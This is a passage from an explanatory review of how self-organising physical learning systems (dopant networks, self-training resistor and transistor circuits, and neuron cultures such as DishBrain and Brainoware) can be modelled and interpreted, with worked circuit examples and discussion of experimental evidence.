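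Wright and colleagues tested the method on laser pulses passing through a crystal. They used the crystal five times in succession, with about 250 physical settings, to tell seven spoken vowels apart. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy, while training entirely in simulation reached only about 40%. The model of the crystal was very accurate and included its noise, but small errors at each pass fed into the next.

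They also tested how much the physical system contributed to accuracy. A vibrating metal plate, with some digital rescaling of its signals, classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly. When they replaced the plate with a step that passed the signal on unchanged and trained again, accuracy fell to about chance.

The method tolerates errors in the model, which makes it practical but limits what its success can prove about the model. A model that was accurate except for a constant offset would still have perfect gradients. Even a model whose internal workings were entirely wrong would train the device as well as a correct one if its gradients roughly matched the device's at the settings visited during training. Rager and Webster expected engineers to train nanowire networks this way, and suggested that the external computer could serve as a reference for understanding the network's dynamics.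 It would be a useful reference for how outputs respond to settings, but successful training would not show that it explains the mechanism.

### Two circuits with the same behaviour

According to the argument from simulation, if a software model reproduces a device, researchers can interpret the model instead. This surrogate meets all six access conditions because it is software. Rager and Webster reply that simulating large physical systems is often infeasible and that even an ideal simulation would need new interpretability methods. Van den Belt and colleagues give some support to the point about scale, saying that the computation surrogates require makes large physical networks hard to train.

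Even a surrogate that matches the device's outputs perfectly could have a different interior. Suppose a sealed box has three terminals, A, B and C. The circuit inside could be a star, in which a 1-ohm resistor joins each terminal to a common centre, or a triangle, in which a 3-ohm resistor joins each pair of terminals. Between A and B, the star has a resistance of 1 + 1 = 2 ohms. The triangle has a direct 3-ohm path in parallel with a 6-ohm path through C, so its resistance is also (3 × 6) / (3 + 6) = 2 ohms.

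The match holds for any voltages at all three terminals. In the star, the centre settles at the average of the three voltages, so the current into A is

I_A = V_A − (V_A + V_B + V_C) / 3 = (2V_A − V_B − V_C) / 3.

In the triangle, the current into A is

I_A = (V_A − V_B) / 3 + (V_A − V_C) / 3 = (2V_A − V_B − V_C) / 3.

The same holds for B and C by symmetry. The two circuits differ inside, but no measurement of steady voltages and currents at the terminals can distinguish them.

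| | Star of 1-ohm resistors | Triangle of 3-ohm resistors |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance between any two terminals | 2 ohms | 2 ohms |
| Heat with 3 volts between A and B and nothing attached to C | 2.25 watts in each of two resistors, none in the third | 3 watts in one resistor, 0.75 watts in each of the others |
| Effect of cutting one resistor | One terminal loses all connection | All three terminals stay connected |

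A researcher who fitted a triangle of resistors to a box containing a star of resistors would predict every current correctly, but ablating the model would give the wrong prediction for damage to the device. A thermal camera inside the box would show which arrangement it contains.

Fixed resistors are an unusually ambiguous case. Measurements at the terminals reveal more about a circuit that responds nonlinearly or changes over time. If the resistors were memristive junctions, for example, a strong voltage would alter the star and the triangle differently, and later readings might tell them apart. Such readings narrow the possibilities but aren't guaranteed to leave only one, and the surrogates in use resemble the silicon much less than a triangle resembles a star. None of the 450 hidden units in the 2020 model stands for a place in the device. Tertilt and colleagues used a surrogate with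 six hidden layers instead of five for a device with the same layout and voltage ranges, and neither number corresponds to anything in the silicon. In the simulation of the 6502 processor, by contrast, each simulated transistor stood for a real one, so forcing it on corresponded to a definite change in the chip.

A surrogate is still useful for questions about behaviour. An inspector can use it to search millions of inputs for any that produce a dangerous output, or to find the electrode to which the output is most sensitive, then check the result on the device. Sometimes the input-output behaviour of each device is also enough to explain a network. Escudero and colleagues trained a simulated network to compute exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²) and penalised unnecessary connections. The remaining connections had learned curves resembling a sine, a square and an exponential. A person can follow how such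 a network computes its answer without knowing how the silicon produces each curve, and could measure the curves directly on the devices. Simplifying the network roughly tripled its mean squared error.

### Where the fit runs out

An owner who only wants to verify a device's behaviour might accept a model whose internal workings differ from the device's, provided its predictions hold wherever the device will operate. The 2020 model covered voltages from −1.2 to 0.6 volts on five electrodes and from −0.7 to 0.3 volts on the other two, and its makers penalised any control setting outside those limits. Tertilt and colleagues narrowed the voltages in their comparison, also to keep the surrogate from extrapolating. The 2020 surrogate consists of flat pieces joined together, so it continues in straight lines far from its data, whereas a real device's current can curve sharply. A power surge or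 a failed control circuit could push a device to voltages that far outside the model's range.

The samples also leave gaps within the range. Spread evenly over seven electrodes, 4.5 million samples give only about nine voltage levels per electrode, 0.1 to 0.2 volts apart. In Tertilt and colleagues' simulations, one region of good XOR settings had the same volume as a five-dimensional cube about 0.17 volts wide. An unwanted function could occupy a region just as small. An average error of 0.35% would not rule it out, because a large error in a tiny region hardly affects the average.

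Van den Belt and colleagues add random noise to the surrogate's output during training to allow for physical noise and the surrogate's own errors. This encourages settings that tolerate small disturbances. But a fitted model tends to make the same error every time it receives the same input, so random noise represents these errors imperfectly.

Devices also change after the software model is fitted. *Dopant Network Processing Units* states that reapplying the control voltages restores a device's function, even after it has been off. On the newer devices, however, Escudero and colleagues had to retrain the output gains (the factors that scale each device's current) using measurements from the hardware. They attribute the mismatch between the surrogate models and the hardware to small errors in the models and to temperature or ageing. Retraining restores performance but does not show which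 of these caused the mismatch.

Temperature alone could matter a good deal. The low-voltage resistance of these devices follows

R = R₀ exp(E / k_B T),

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the activation energy E is typically 0.3 to 0.4 electronvolts. Near room temperature, this means a change of about 4% to 5% for each degree. Slow noise adds to the problem. Chen, Bobbert and van der Wiel (2021), in *1/f Noise and Machine Intelligence in a Nonlinear Dopant Atom Network*, studied noise in the dopant network that is stronger at lower frequencies, so a longer recording tends to reveal larger drifts.

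A model of one device is also an unreliable guide to another. Van den Belt and colleagues trained small classifiers on surrogates of two devices, 250 times for each task. Two inputs and two control voltages could be assigned to the seven electrodes in 210 ways. On the first device, the five most common assignments accounted for 38% of the results on one task and 50% on the other, compared with about 2% expected by chance. A different set was most common on the second device. Escudero and colleagues found that networks mixing surrogates of different devices performed as well as networks using a single one. Variation between devices therefore need not harm performance, at least in simulation, but an explanation of why one device needs a certain electrode may not apply to another.

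Each device therefore needs its own measurements, and new ones when it drifts. Escudero and colleagues waited 5 milliseconds for their instruments to settle before each reading. At that rate, 4.5 million readings would take more than six hours.

### A model built from physics

A model built from the device's physics could do better than a surrogate, because its parts would stand for things in the silicon. Mean-field models of nanowires go part of the way, with equations derived from physics but constants fitted to measurements. Tertilt and colleagues went further. They placed 200 boron dopants at random in a simulated disc 150 nanometres wide and let electrons hop between them. A hop over a distance r that costs energy ΔE happened at the rate

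Γ = ν₀ exp(−2r/a − ΔE / k_B T),

where ν₀ is a basic attempt rate and a sets how far an electron can easily hop. The simulation follows each hop, so it can show where the current flows.

Tertilt and colleagues compared two simulated devices with a surrogate model of a real one. The overall strength of the nonlinear effects was similar. But in the surrogate, control voltages that increased the effect of one input nearly always increased the effect of the other too, with a correlation of 0.945. In the simulated devices, the correlation was only 0.468 and 0.348. They still considered the agreement remarkable, given that the number of dopants in the real device was very uncertain and they had modelled the electrodes only roughly. The comparison was statistical, so it tested a model of this type of device rather than a map of one particular device.

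A later paper, *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (Kareem, Cassola and colleagues, 2026), disputes the hopping account and concludes that the room-temperature devices need neither hopping nor disorder. Defects at the etched surface trap most of the free charge. Charge entering from the electrodes then alters the electric field that drives it, making the current nonlinear. The researchers built test strips with contacts at different distances L and measured the voltage at which the current changed from one regime to the next. This voltage rose roughly with L², as the theory predicts. The fit implied a density of fixed charge close to the wafer's original doping density, about a thousandth of what the implanted boron alone would suggest.

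This evidence is stronger than a good fit on one device, because varying the length and temperature tests predictions that can differ between the theories. It is not conclusive for every device. The simulations covered two contacts instead of eight, and matched the experiments only when Kareem and colleagues assumed that some of the boron was electrically inactive. Their main experiments were on the newer devices. They suspect that the older, cold devices share the same mechanism, because hopping could explain those only with an unusually high activation energy.

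A measurement inside the device could test the theories more directly. In Tertilt and colleagues' model, charge hops between dopants close to the surface, while in Kareem and colleagues' simulations the current flows several tens of nanometres below it. To distinguish the two, an instrument would have to resolve depths of tens of nanometres in a running device 300 nanometres wide. It would also have to leave the trapped and moving charges almost undisturbed, since they shape the current. The test would be most convincing if researchers used each model to predict the result beforehand, did not adjust its constants afterwards, and then used it to predict the effect of a deliberate change. For example, they could apply a voltage to the silicon beneath the device, which Kareem and colleagues expect to push charge out of the interior and make the response more nonlinear.

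Confirming the mechanism would still not give a complete model of any one device. If hopping dominates, the modeller needs the positions of about 200 dopants. If Kareem and colleagues are right, exact positions should matter less, though local differences in doping, surface defects and contacts would still affect the current. They expect settings to transfer more easily between devices, and propose future versions with engineered doping profiles, which would make the device's behaviour depend less on chance.

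## Resistor networks that train themselves: reading the learned task from the physics

Dopant networks are hard to model accurately because nobody has mapped their interiors. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania have avoided this problem by building learning circuits from ordinary electronic parts. They know every connection, and training sets only the conductances, so the circuits are only partly self-organising. Members of the same group have also worked out how small test currents could reveal which parts of a trained network matter to its task, even to someone who doesn't know the task. Their evidence comes from theory and from simulations of plain resistors.

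### Coupled learning

In these circuits the edges are adjustable resistors and the nodes are the points where they meet. The user applies input voltages at some nodes and reads the answer as a voltage at others. Each edge adjusts itself by a rule called coupled learning, which uses only the voltages at the edge's own two ends, whereas physics-aware training needs a software model of the device. *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020) sets out the general theory of coupled learning.

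The rule compares two states of the network. In the free state, the trainer applies only the inputs and lets the output settle. In the clamped state, the trainer applies the same inputs and also holds the output at a voltage closer to the right answer:

V_clamped = V_free + η (V_target − V_free).

The nudge η lies between 0 and 1. Each edge then changes its conductance k by

Δk = γ [(free voltage drop)² − (clamped voltage drop)²],

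where γ is the learning rate.

The simplest example is a voltage divider, two resistors in series across a 1-volt supply with the output taken between them. Both conductances start at 1, so the free output is 0.5 volts. The target is 0.6 volts, the nudge is full (η = 1), and γ = 1.

| | Resistor between supply and output | Resistor between output and ground |
|---|---|---|
| Free voltage drop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
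| Clamped voltage drop | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Change in conductance | 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09 | 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 |
| New conductance | 1.09 | 0.89 |

The new free output is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.89), or about 0.55 volts. A second update brings it to about 0.58 volts, and the steps shrink as the two states converge.

The rule works because a resistor network settles at the voltages that dissipate the least power. Holding the output anywhere else takes extra power. An edge dissipates k × (drop)², so lowering k where the clamped drop is larger, and raising it where the free drop is larger, reduces the clamped state's power relative to the free state's. In the divider, the extra power falls from 0.02 to about 0.005 after one update. In theory the nudge should be tiny, because the rule then closely approximates gradient descent, but a tiny nudge would be lost in electrical noise, so the experimenters used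 values from 0.1 to 1.

A single circuit can't be in the free and clamped states at once, so Dillavou, Stern and colleagues built two copies of the network, one for each state (*Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, 2021). Matching edges in the two copies always have the same resistance, and each pair has a small comparison circuit. An outside controller supplies the examples and the right answers, but it never specifies how an edge should change.

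### Sixteen resistors, then thirty-two transistors

The 2021 circuit had 16 edges, each with 128 possible resistances. It used only the sign of the coupled-learning rule, so each update moved an edge's resistance one step up or down. The first task was to produce 3 volts at three outputs when the inputs were 5, 1 and 0 volts, and the mean squared error fell by more than four orders of magnitude. In the second, two outputs had to follow two linear equations, and the error on test inputs fell by more than two orders of magnitude. The circuit also learned to distinguish three species of iris by their measurements. After training on 30 flowers, it classified over 95% of the other 120 correctly, compared with 98% for a standard linear classifier in software.

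Dillavou and colleagues then removed five edges, one every 100 training steps, choosing edges whose loss raised the error. Each time, the error jumped and further training brought it down again. This shows that a damaged circuit can relearn its task while the trainer keeps supplying the right answers. An inspector using ablation to study a circuit should therefore switch off learning first, or the remaining edges will compensate for the missing one.

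The circuit also learned seven tasks in succession and later relearned one of them twice. It reached different resistances each time, and they continued to drift after it had solved the task. An inspector therefore can't check a circuit against a standard list of resistances. The circuit's error on the repeated task started about as high as it had the first time, so it had retained little of its earlier training. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) addresses this kind of forgetting.

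The 2021 circuit updated all its edges on a shared clock, but *Desynchronous Learning in a Physics-Driven Learning Network* (2022) showed in simulation and experiment that such networks also learn when edges update at different times.

Networks of plain resistors are linear, so they can't compute XOR. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, replaced the resistors with 32 pairs of transistors. A capacitor at each pair stores a gate voltage G, which sets the conductance:

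K ∝ G − V_th − V_avg.

V_th is a fixed threshold of about 0.7 volts, and V_avg is the average of the voltages at the transistor's two ends. Because V_avg changes with the inputs, the conductance does too, which makes the network nonlinear. The circuit learned XOR in about five seconds and a bent line through eight points in about four. Once trained, it gives an answer within microseconds. The paper also calls this circuit robust to damage, but the evidence it cites is from the 2021 experiment.

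Across 29 curve-fitting tasks, the circuit generally corrected the average output first, then the slope, then the curvature. In one task, Dillavou and colleagues could match the first two corrections to particular edges. During the first 0.04 seconds of training, the edges between the output and the constant voltages changed. Over the next 0.36 seconds, the output's connections to the variable input strengthened relative to its connections to the constant voltages. Later changes were harder to interpret, because small biases in the update circuits pushed many gate voltages to extremes with little effect on the output.

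This circuit comes closer to meeting the access conditions than any of the nanowire or dopant devices. Amplifiers at every node and every gate capacitor let an instrument read all 64 voltages without disturbing them, and one switch freezes learning. But the instrument resolves gate voltages only to about 40 millivolts, and Dillavou and colleagues often saw the output improve through the combined effect of changes too small for it to register. The frozen state also fades because the capacitors do not hold their voltages reliably. The team expects later versions to store the values digitally.

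### Soft patterns and sensitive edges

Even accurate gate voltage values would not show what the edges do together. In its theoretical work, the group looks for this in how a network responds to small currents.

Suppose 1 amp flows through three resistors in series with conductances of 10, 0.1 and 10 siemens. The voltage drop across each resistor is 1/k, where k is its conductance, so the drops are 0.1, 10 and 0.1 volts. The total voltage is the sum of these drops, so it changes with each conductance at a rate of −1/k², which is minus the square of that resistor's drop. The rates are −0.01, −100 and −0.01. Measuring the drops is therefore enough to show that a small change in the middle conductance would affect the total voltage most.

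In a larger network, certain patterns of node voltages are soft, meaning that a weak current produces them, while others are stiff and need a strong one. Each pattern v has a number λ that measures its stiffness, and the network's response to a set of currents I is

V = Σ (v · I / λ) v,

summed over all the patterns. Soft patterns dominate because λ is in the denominator. According to *The Physical Effects of Learning* (2023), training makes a network more conductive and its response lower dimensional, so that fewer patterns account for it.

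The error has stiff directions too, in the space of conductances. These are combinations of edges where a small change does the most harm to the trained task. Finding them normally requires knowing the task. Stern, Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Physical networks become what they learn*, derived a link between these stiff directions and the soft voltage patterns. If a network has learned one constraint and its softest pattern is much softer than the rest, then the output shifts with the conductance of edge i at a rate of about

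g_i ≈ −2 (ab / λ₁²) × (drop across edge i in the softest pattern)².

Here a and b measure how strongly the input and the output couple to that pattern. Both depend on the task but are the same for every edge, so an inspector can rank the edges by importance from the drops alone. The inspector can estimate the pattern by applying small random disturbances and recording the response.

In one simulation, Stern and colleagues trained a network to copy the voltage across one pair of nodes to another pair. Training divided the network into two regions of nearly uniform voltage, separated by a "crack" of poorly conducting edges. The softest pattern showed the same two regions, with its largest voltage drops along the crack, and changing the conductances there raised the error most. In 300 other simulated networks, the full formula behind this approximation closely matched the most sensitive combination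 of edges once the training error was small enough.

An inspector who found such a pattern would know which nodes rise and fall together and which edges keep them apart, but couldn't identify the task from the pattern alone. A different pair of output nodes on opposite sides of the same crack would show nearly the same voltage, so the inspector couldn't tell which pair the trainer used. Some soft patterns also come from the network's layout rather than from training. Stern and colleagues expect these to have little connection with the learned response, but an inspector who doesn't know that response can't use this to rule them out. A measurement made before training would help.

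### Walls and corridors

Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, extended the method to tasks with several constraints. They define the susceptibility of an edge as

‖s_i‖² = Σ (drop across edge i when a unit current enters node a)²,

summed over all nodes a. To measure it, an experimenter would inject a current at each node in turn and record the drop across every edge. The result depends on the wiring and the conductances, and requires no knowledge of the task.

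They tested the idea on simulated networks of 300 nodes. After a network had learned two equations with four coefficients in total, its error had four stiff directions. The edges that mattered most in those directions also tended to have high susceptibility. The same held for a task with ten coefficients and for a classifier that sorted points into three groups with 99% accuracy on the training data.

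The conductance of an edge was usually a poor guide to its importance. When Guzman and colleagues trained four networks on the same task from different starting conductances, the final conductances were also very different. But in every case the highly susceptible edges conducted worse than their neighbours, so a map that highlighted only the best conductors would miss them. Some of these edges form walls that hold a voltage difference, and others line corridors that steer current to a particular place.

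The walls and corridors can explain how a network solves its task. In the four-coefficient task, one output had to equal 0.2 times the first input plus 0.1 times the second. This output was about equally far from both inputs, and training had weakened the second input's influence by placing a wall between it and the output. An inspector who did not know the task would see the wall but not know why it was there.

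Guzman and colleagues say that such physical insight is impossible in artificial neural networks because they have no physical landscape. This method can't be used on them for that reason, but other methods can provide the same kind of knowledge. For example, ablation also identifies important parts, although the experimenter has to choose a behaviour to test.

A hardware test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could freeze a trained 16-edge circuit, inject small currents, predict from the response which edges matter most, and then remove those edges and some others for comparison. The 2021 experiment already included the removal step, but the experimenters found the important edges by trial.

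### When the response is no longer linear

The theory describes responses to weak inputs, where doubling the current doubles the voltages. In a network of plain resistors this holds at any input strength, so one set of soft patterns describes the network completely. The transistor circuit can produce XOR, which no single linear response can do, so an inspector would need separate measurements around each input of interest. That is manageable for XOR's four inputs, but 64 on-off pixels have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

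More complicated nonlinear networks may settle into several different states for the same input. Guzman and colleagues expect each state to have its own susceptibilities and leave their study to future work. Learning several tasks makes interpretation harder even in a linear network. Stern and colleagues say that matching patterns to constraints becomes more complicated when several soft patterns matter. Susceptibility still identifies the important edges, but it gives only one total for each edge, so it doesn't show which task the edge serves.

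Knowing the learning rule and the training examples is also not enough to predict what a circuit will do on other inputs. *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers* (Dangol, 2026) reports, from proofs and simulations, that multiplying all the starting conductances by the same factor changes what a circuit learns if some of its elements are fixed, as in real laboratory circuits, but not if training can adjust every element.

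Dangol simulated 20 circuit layouts, each with 16 edges, four of which were fixed. All the circuits reached the same very small training error, but changing the scale of their starting conductances by a factor of two or four altered their outputs on a grid of test inputs. The median change was 12% when the fixed edges were rectifiers, which pass current mainly in one direction, and 8% when they were plain resistors. A single fixed rectifier was enough to produce the effect. To reconstruct a circuit's training, an auditor would therefore need its starting conductances as well as the examples, and would still have to allow for biases in the update circuits.

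### Thousands of transistors in simulation

No physical transistor circuit of this type has had more than 32 edges, according to Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) used a 32-edge circuit to study an effect known from software, in which the error on new examples rises and then falls again as a model grows. *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a transistor network to learning from rewards, including a navigation task with nine states. An auditor may have less information about a network that learns from rewards, because the training record need not include the right answer for each input.

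Pandey and colleagues simulated much larger circuits with a detailed model of a commercial transistor.

| Task | Transistors | Hidden nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify radar returns | 147 | 5 | 69 of 71 test cases correct (97.2%) |
| Recognise 8 × 8-pixel digits | 1,247 | None | 353 of 360 test images correct (98.1%) |
| Generate sentences from 122 words and symbols | 13,664 | None | 94.8% to 100% grammatical, depending on the readout setting |

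The digit network is also fairly easy to interpret. For each digit and each pixel, Pandey and colleagues calculated how much a small change in the pixel's voltage would change the digit's score, multiplied this by the pixel's voltage, and averaged the result over the test images. The resulting map for 3 shows positive evidence along the top bar and the lower right, and negative evidence on the left, where an 8 or a 5 would have ink. Training also turned off 225 of the 1,247 transistors, which leaves fewer to explain.

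This success depends partly on the layout. The two largest networks have no hidden nodes, so each output voltage depends only on the inputs and on the edges that lead directly to that output. With plain resistors, it would simply be an average of the inputs weighted by conductance:

V_out = Σ k_i V_i / Σ k_i.

Transistors make this relationship nonlinear, but each output can still be studied separately. The radar network has hidden nodes, but training changed the gate voltages on the edges from the inputs to those nodes by an average of only 4.7 millivolts, compared with 546 millivolts on the edges directly from inputs to outputs. The simulations show that coupled learning works with thousands of edges, but they give much less evidence about whether anyone could interpret a large network that relied on its hidden nodes.

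Copying a trained network looks more promising in simulation. Pandey and colleagues varied the threshold and strength of each transistor in the trained digit network to simulate loading the same gate voltages onto another chip. Accuracy barely fell until the variation exceeded ten times the level they took from the specifications of real transistors. Unlike a copy of Thompson's evolved circuit, a copy of this network should therefore perform about as well as the original, though it might make different mistakes.

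Larger physical circuits would need more measuring equipment. Dillavou and colleagues estimate that standard chip-making could fit about ten million edges into 10 square millimetres. At 10 microseconds per gate voltage, one instrument would read them all in 100 seconds, but every edge would need a connection to it. The circuit can learn and run without these connections, and Dillavou and colleagues see not needing individually addressable components as an advantage of a large version of their design. A manufacturer trying to save space would have good reason to leave the connections out.

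## Living neurons on electrode arrays

A dish of living neurons, like a self-training resistor circuit, can run without a connection to every part. Some laboratories and at least one company now compute with neurons grown on electrode arrays, which are chips with small metal contacts that can record from cells and stimulate them. Biologists can study these cultures with tools that nanowire researchers lack, including drugs that block one type of connection between neurons and stains that identify types of cell. These tools have helped explain how a culture briefly holds a rhythm, but it is much less clear how a culture gets better at a task.

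### From cells to signals

Neurons send each other spikes across contacts called synapses, whose strength changes with activity. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which single layers of neurons grow on an array of about 26,000 electrodes covering 8 square millimetres. Some cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. In both, the cells grew branches and connected without any plan from the experimenters. Mouse cultures were ready after about 10 days, while most human cultures took about 80.

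The array records from only 1,024 electrodes at a time. With 800,000 to a million cells on each chip, that is one recording site for every 800 to 1,000 cells. The electrodes also detect spikes but not the strength of synapses, so they miss much of the internal state that determines how the culture will respond next.

Stimulation makes recording harder, because software can mistake a stimulating pulse for neural activity. In a pilot study by Kagan and colleagues, an algorithm chose between several ways of turning spikes into moves in a game. When they ran it on chips that held only liquid, its choices made them suspect that their pulses were leaking into the readings. Without these cell-free chips, they might have attributed an effect of the electronics to the neurons. They changed the software to ignore all recorded activity whenever it sent a pulse.

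### Playing Pong

In the game Pong, a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Kagan and colleagues connected the cultures to a simple version of the game as follows.

1. Eight electrodes stimulate one part of the culture. Which electrode is active shows where the ball is relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rises from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approaches.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts spikes in two "motor" regions. More activity in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
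3. If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same short, regular burst.
4. If it misses, the electrodes deliver irregular pulses for four seconds. After a pause, the ball restarts in a random direction.

The software adjusts for differences in the two regions' overall activity, but it has no trained readout layer, so any learning has to happen in the neurons. The design comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to the theory, living systems act to keep their sensations predictable, so neurons should come to avoid activity that leads to irregular pulses.

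The main experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes, including 101 with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human cultures. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the mouse and human cultures that received stimulation returned the ball more times per rally in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control. The noise-driven paddle moved the most but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement doesn't explain the improvement.

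The effect was modest. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, wrote that the cultures played better than chance "but otherwise not very well". The human cultures also performed worse than the cell-free chips at first, so part of their gain only made up for that poor start. When Kagan and colleagues counted only rallies of more than three hits, the human cultures ended ahead of the simulated paddle but not clearly ahead of the other controls.

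A second experiment varied the feedback. Cultures that received both kinds of burst improved. Cultures that received silence after a miss, followed by a restart, did not improve significantly over time, so information about the ball was not enough to produce improvement. They still did better than cultures for which the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Kagan and colleagues did not deliver the same bursts at times unrelated to play, but they suggest doing so in future work to show whether the timing mattered or only the extra stimulation.

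### What changed inside the culture

The team looked for changes inside the cultures by estimating functional connectivity, the statistical relationship between activity in different places. They counted spikes in 100-millisecond intervals and correlated the counts in the stimulated region with those in the motor regions. The correlations were stronger during play than at rest. The motor regions were also more often active one at a time, which steering the paddle requires.

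These findings are consistent with the culture having reorganised itself, but the stimulation could explain the stronger correlations more simply. During play, pulses arrive in one region and spread, which could make distant groups of neurons fire together even if no synapse had changed. The correlation between the two motor regions did fall during the first five minutes of play, but time accounted for only 1.3% of its variation.

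Cultures with very uneven activity in the two motor regions never outperformed the controls. This finding is more useful to an inspector because it identifies a condition for success and could help predict which cultures will fail, but it doesn't show how a successful culture links the ball's position to the paddle.

The team also tested the theory of surprise by measuring the entropy of the neurons' activity,

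H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each pattern of activity. Entropy is higher when activity is less predictable. It rose after the irregular bursts, as the theory predicted. But after adjustment for the number of spikes, it was even higher after silence, although the cultures that received silence learned less. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive, and argue that minimising average surprise is too simple an account of adaptive behaviour.

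### A goal, or a pattern that survives

Kagan and colleagues concluded that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior" and were the first to pursue a goal in a dish. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers disputed the claim of intelligence and sentience and called the scientific community's negative reaction legitimate.

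The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had used "sentience" in a deliberately modest, technical sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They rejected the charge of overselling, noted that researchers have at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries. They also accepted that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics named. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

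The definition settles little about the mechanism, since a nanowire network whose junctions adapt to its inputs would arguably satisfy it too. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) described the behaviour as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The NESS explains how such responses could look like pursuit of a goal. If regular pulses stabilise connections and irregular ones disrupt them, activity that happens to produce hits will tend to survive. Kagan and colleagues themselves mention a similar mechanism as a possible way for the free energy principle to work in neurons.

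The experiment can't easily separate predictability from disruption, because the two kinds of burst differed in several ways.

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Pulse rate | 100 per second | 5 per second |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a pause |
| Pattern | All eight electrodes together | Random electrodes at random times |

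One test of why cultures improve at Pong would be to follow each miss with a strong burst that is always the same, and each hit with a weak burst that varies. If cultures seek predictable input, they should get worse at the game. If strong stimulation disrupts the connections that were active during a miss, the cultures should still improve. Either result would be better evidence about the mechanism than another demonstration of longer rallies.

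### An organoid as a reservoir

In 2023, Feng Guo and his colleagues at Indiana University reported Brainoware, a system that puts a brain organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells, on an electrode array. The organoid serves as the reservoir in reservoir computing. According to Freethink's *Cyborg computer combining AI and human brain cells really works*, the team took 240 recordings of eight Japanese speakers saying vowels, converted them into electrical pulses, and trained software to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. The software was a logistic regression, which weights the firing rates and adds them up.

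Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% in two days, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In a second task, the system had to predict the Hénon map, a standard test of chaotic behaviour in which each pair of numbers determines the next:

x_next = 1 − a x² + y

y_next = b x.

Brainoware's score rose from 0.356 to 0.812, according to New Atlas' *Cyborg computer with living brain organoid aces machine learning tests*. It was still less accurate than conventional systems on speech.

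Decoding a speaker from firing rates doesn't explain how the tissue separated the voices, although Guo describes the output layer as trained "to interpret" the organoid's output. A rising score could also come from changes in the tissue, the readout or both. Researchers can separate these effects by blocking plasticity with a drug while the readout continues to train. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* (2026) reports that the organoid's functional connectivity changed, which suggests that the tissue contributed. But the same review points out that a flat array reaches only neurons near the organoid's surface, so it would miss deeper changes.

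### The CL1

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, has since built a self-contained machine called the CL1 and lets customers run experiments on it over the internet. Its founder, Hon Weng Chong, describes the machine in *Living computers* (2026), an interview with Michael Frazis. A typical chip has about 200,000 human neurons and 64 electrodes, or one electrode for about 3,100 neurons. That is fewer electrodes per neuron than DishBrain had, although the company chose smaller cultures partly because they are easier to understand.

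In 2026 the CL1 attracted wide attention when Sean Cole, a student at the University of Sussex, used it to play the video game Doom. Software has to turn the game into electrical pulses and the neurons' spikes into moves, so the play alone doesn't show how much the neurons contributed. Chong says that neurons need up to 5,000 times less data than standard learning algorithms to learn Pong. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) makes a similar comparison using DishBrain cultures. Faster learning would be valuable, but it wouldn't explain how the neurons learn.

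Chong comes closer to an explanation with the branching ratio σ, the average number of further spikes that one spike triggers. If A₀ neurons fire at first, then after n steps the number firing is roughly

A_n = A₀ σⁿ.

With σ = 0.8, activity falls to about a tenth after ten steps. With σ = 1.2, it grows sixfold, and sustained growth resembles a seizure. Chong says that cultures drift away from σ = 1 without structured input and return towards it while playing Pong. The company now uses this kind of measure to judge how well a culture processes information. The measure might help detect an unhealthy culture, but two cultures with σ = 1 could have learned entirely different things. Chong says there is "still a lot we do not fully understand" about how these systems work.

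### Looking for a memory with light

In *Detection of Memory Engrams in Mammalian Neuronal Circuits*, Niewinski, Hernandez and Colicos (2024) asked the narrower question of whether a culture keeps firing in a rhythm after the stimulation that imposed it has stopped. An engram here is a pattern of activity, whereas in nanowires it is a change in conductance.

The researchers grew neurons from newborn rats on silicon wafers for several weeks, without an electrode array. A dye that brightens when calcium enters a cell let a camera follow hundreds of individual neurons. To stimulate the neurons, they shone light on part of the wafer, which made the silicon there conductive, and applied voltage pulses that made the neurons above it fire. They recorded a minute of spontaneous activity, imposed a rhythm for 10 seconds, then recorded for another minute. The table shows how much more often the gaps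 between a neuron's spikes matched the imposed rhythm after the stimulation than before it.

| Stimulation | Average increase | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pulses per second | 55% | 16 |
| 5 pulses per second | 123% | 23 |
| 8 pulses per second | 513% | 22 |
| 8 per second, with CNQX | 60% | 8 |
| 8 per second, with APV | 68% | 8 |
| 8 per second, with KYNA | 37% | 9 |

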